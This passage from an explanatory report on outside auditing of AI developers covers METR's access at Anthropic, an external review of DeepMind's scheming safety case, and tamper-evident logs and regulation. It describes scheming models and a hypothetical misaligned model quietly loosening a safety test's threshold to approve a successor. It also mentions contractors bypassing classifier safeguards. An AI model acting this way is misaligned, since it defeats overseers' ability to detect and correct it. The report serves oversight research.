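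Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. These terms followed a dispute in which, CNA reported, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

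METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In one case it questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Such reviews can happen only when Anthropic produces a report, which its policy requires every three to six months.

A separate METR investigation, published on 5 November, better illustrates what inside access can add. For 11 weeks, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The estimate included unreleased models. With only the public models, someone could still argue that progress had jumped once without a lasting change of pace, as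 Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The investigation was not about safeguards, but its result matters for the safety margin because safeguards have to improve faster when models do.

Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

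The embedded team's small size is another limit. Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Krell said that large banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of established process, while METR's six will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. The comparison also fails because banks do not choose their examiners.

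More companies will soon have auditors of some kind. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord that included a promise to work with an external auditor or evaluator. On 3 December they agreed to hire one by the end of the month, and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord is voluntary and sets no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. A company could probably satisfy it with a few weeks of AAL-1 testing.

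### Reviewing a safety case from outside

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. The company argued that a model could cause severe harm by scheming only if it understood its own situation and could hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans. Its tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not that capable.

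In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the safety case without access to Google DeepMind's internal records. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on it for three months. Google DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

The reviewers doubted that severe harm requires such skill at hiding. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. In each case, one faulty change reached a sensitive system because the ordinary controls failed, and nobody had hidden it. The reviewers also judged that the test results were only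 weak evidence that the model lacked the relevant abilities in actual use.

The reviewers found large gaps in the published material. Google DeepMind did not define severe harm, specify which teams would use the model or describe how it would oversee them. The reviewers could not tell whether the safety case had influenced the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro. To continue their review, they drew up their own model of the system with 11 components, including access controls, safety monitors, logs and incident response. The company's tests covered only one of these, the language model. Staff could therefore weaken any of the others without changing the test results.

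The safety case was also meant to cover the model's immediate successors for four months, but Google DeepMind did not tie that period to measurable conditions. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers specify which changes, such as an updated model or a wider deployment, require a new assessment. They warn that otherwise even a good safety case "degrades silently" as the system changes.

Reliance on AI could also erode safeguards. In one scenario, staff first give a model low-risk jobs, such as writing documentation and tests. It does well, so they let it do more and check it less. Eventually it writes most of the new software or runs much of the company's research, and people no longer understand the work well enough to notice a fault or intervene. This can happen even if the model is trying to do what its developer wants. In a related scenario, a misaligned model slightly loosens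 the scoring threshold of a safety test, and the company later uses that test to approve a more capable successor.

The reviewers consider erosion through reliance highly plausible without strong oversight, because organisations in other industries have drifted in similar ways, but they did not observe it at Google DeepMind. Two of the reviewers, Fillingham and Walpole, also worked on the coding-agent study by Carlucci and colleagues, so the two papers are not fully independent support for it.

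Google DeepMind may have internal documents that fill some of these gaps. The reviewers praised the company for publishing its argument at all and said the shortcomings reflected the state of the whole field. Their work suggests that outsiders can find weak assumptions in a published argument with modest resources, but would need inside access to learn whether a particular control had changed.

### What regulators can demand

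Companies write the quarterly summaries of internal-use risk that California's Office of Emergency Services receives, and the summaries are confidential. Carlucci and colleagues could not identify from public sources who inside a company has to prepare them, and thought this gap especially important because the law requires the summaries. A short summary of catastrophic risk might also leave out that analysts now review half as many alerts.

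The EU's AI Office gets six-monthly reports from companies that have signed its Code of Practice. Under the AI Act, it can also request documents and, if these are not enough, demand access to a model, including its source code.

In the US, government testing of AI models before release is voluntary. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as having agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models. Tests before release can't detect changes a company later makes to its safeguards.

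Illinois will be the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers every year, starting in 2028. Auditors will have to assess a developer's internal controls, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. This could let them see permission rules and alert reviews. But part of the audit checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company that has openly relaxed its framework can pass with weaker safeguards.

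Legal summaries differ on what Illinois officials will receive. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says a state agency and the attorney general will get the full audit reports, while the other article describes a redacted version. The difference matters for detecting erosion because a company is likely to redact the details that attackers could use, such as thresholds.

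The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can compel companies to hand over records. In October 2026 it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The demands, each more than 50 pages long, cover safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also intends to question senior executives under oath (The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*).

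The FTC is interested in misleading safety claims, among other things, and a company's internal records might show that it kept advertising a safeguard after weakening it. The company also has much less control over the scope of a subpoena than over the scope of an audit it has arranged. But the FTC started this inquiry after a series of incidents and has no duty to look again next year. It declined to give CBS News further details, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the documents show any weakened safeguards.

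### What employees can report

An employee may notice something no auditor thinks to ask about, such as the end of a weekly review meeting. The AI laws of California, New York and Illinois protect whistleblowers, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Of the three, only California's was in force in December 2026. Illinois will require large developers to set up anonymous reporting channels from 2028.

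California's AI law protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. These terms fit a sudden, serious failure better than a gradual weakening of safeguards. An engineer who watches a threshold fall a little each month may never see a change that counts as a danger or a violation, and may not hold one of the protected jobs.

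Public warnings from staff do not always concern a particular safeguard. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, and Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that this was partly because people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. This warning about the technology gives an auditor no specific change to investigate.

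The outside tip about contractors using Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers was much more specific. But the contractors had exploited a flaw to get around the safeguard, and the company had not loosened it.

Journalists can sometimes do similar work with public documents, as Obsolete did with Anthropic's dropped promise to define ASL-4. Obsolete later added that a redline on the company's website did discuss the change. Public documents would not have revealed a lowered alert threshold.

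### Logs that reveal tampering

An auditor who arrives in December needs to know that the records from March are complete. A tamper-evident log can help without making the records public. Each time someone changes a safeguard, the company adds an entry with the date, the old and new settings, and the approver's name. Software then computes a hash, the short code described earlier, from the new entry and the previous entry's hash. Each hash therefore depends on all the entries so far. If someone later deletes entry 40 or alters its date, the hashes from that entry onward no longer match.

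The company could still rewrite the log and recompute all the hashes. To prevent this, it can publish the latest hash every day or send it to an outsider. When auditors receive the full log in confidence, they recompute the hashes and compare them with the earlier ones. A mismatch means the log is not the one the company had at the time.

The hashes cannot show whether staff recorded every change. To ensure they did, the company would need software that blocks any new setting without a log entry. Auditors could also visit unannounced and compare the settings on live servers with the latest entries. Even then, the log would miss a decline in safeguards that nobody decided on, because it records only decisions.

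The basic technique is common in software engineering. Git, a widely used program for tracking changes to code, links each change to earlier ones with hashes. But a company can rewrite its own Git history, so an outsider still has to hold copies of the hashes to detect this.

Brundage and colleagues include tamper-evident logging across a company's whole infrastructure only at AAL-4, which was not yet feasible in January 2026. A log of safeguard settings alone would be much simpler. It is unclear whether any AI developer keeps one.

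### Security, cost and independence

Giving outsiders access creates security risks. An attacker could learn from a list of alert thresholds how much suspicious activity goes unnoticed, and every additional laptop with employee-level access increases the risk of theft. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to a few auditors, on company premises and under strict confidentiality agreements. They also suggest having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share. But if the company supplies that system, the auditors have to trust a model from the company they are auditing.

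Cost is a weaker objection to auditing the largest developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. The Illinois audit rule applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so even a $5 million audit would cost less than 1% of their revenue. Finding qualified auditors may be harder than paying for them, because an audit team needs expertise in AI, security and governance.

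Independence is harder to secure. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can hire a more lenient one next time. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and want staff to wait before moving between auditors and AI companies. At AAL-3, someone other than the company would have to pay the auditor. Some of this group work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have an interest in the growth of auditing.

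Illinois requires auditors to be free of financial conflicts, and new California laws create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A draft federal bill from Anthropic would let companies pay their evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). That would rule out paying for a favourable verdict, but evaluators would still know the company could replace them.

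Some companies also question whether auditors can judge safety objectively. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that Illinois would force private actors to make "highly subjective determinations" (WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026)). The objection has some merit as long as nobody agrees on how much risk is acceptable. It applies less to factual questions, such as whether a classifier's threshold has changed since last year.

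Finally, staff may start to write for the audit. An engineer who expects outsiders to read a decision record may leave out doubts and add reasons that sound good, then discuss the real problem by phone. The records would look better without any change in practice. This concern applies to audits in general, and nobody has measured how common the problem is at AI companies. Auditors can limit it by relying on evidence that staff do not write for them, such as live settings and logs of when people opened alerts. They can also speak to staff in private, as METR proposed the day before Anthropic announced its access.

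### The bills before Congress

No federal law yet requires AI companies to open their records to auditors. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary transparency extends only as far as companies allow, and asked for mandatory, independent audits (ARI, 2026).

By early December, Congress had three major AI proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

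| Proposal | Who would do the evaluations | Other main features |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

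The SAFE AI Act would take the most control of access away from the companies, because they would neither choose nor pay the evaluators. It would cover models for internal use as well as public release. However, the evaluators would mainly test models before deployment, and an engineer can loosen a classifier or an alert threshold at any time afterwards.

Another part of the draft, more relevant to gradual erosion, would let CAISI require companies to maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight. If CAISI defined a level in measurable terms, such as the share of agent-written code that people must review, it would work like a frozen baseline. A company would break the rule if the share reviewed fell below that level as its agents wrote more code.

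Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. In mid-2026, Anthropic launched models about once every three weeks. At that pace, it would have about 26 more launches during those 18 months.

The FRONTIER Act might offer another way to examine companies' everyday practices. The version introduced in July 2026 would let the government license independent organisations to assess companies' practices and how the companies respond to risks they detect, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). These reviewers could ask how quickly staff handle alerts and whether staff have become slower.

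Anthropic's draft would also have evaluators assess companies periodically. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of certain catastrophes would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, but a slowly weakening safeguard might not trigger this requirement until very late.

The SAFE AI Act was the only one of the three main proposals with formal support from both parties in early December, and it had just one Republican backer. President Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, which Reuters took as a sign that he would not sign new rules for AI.
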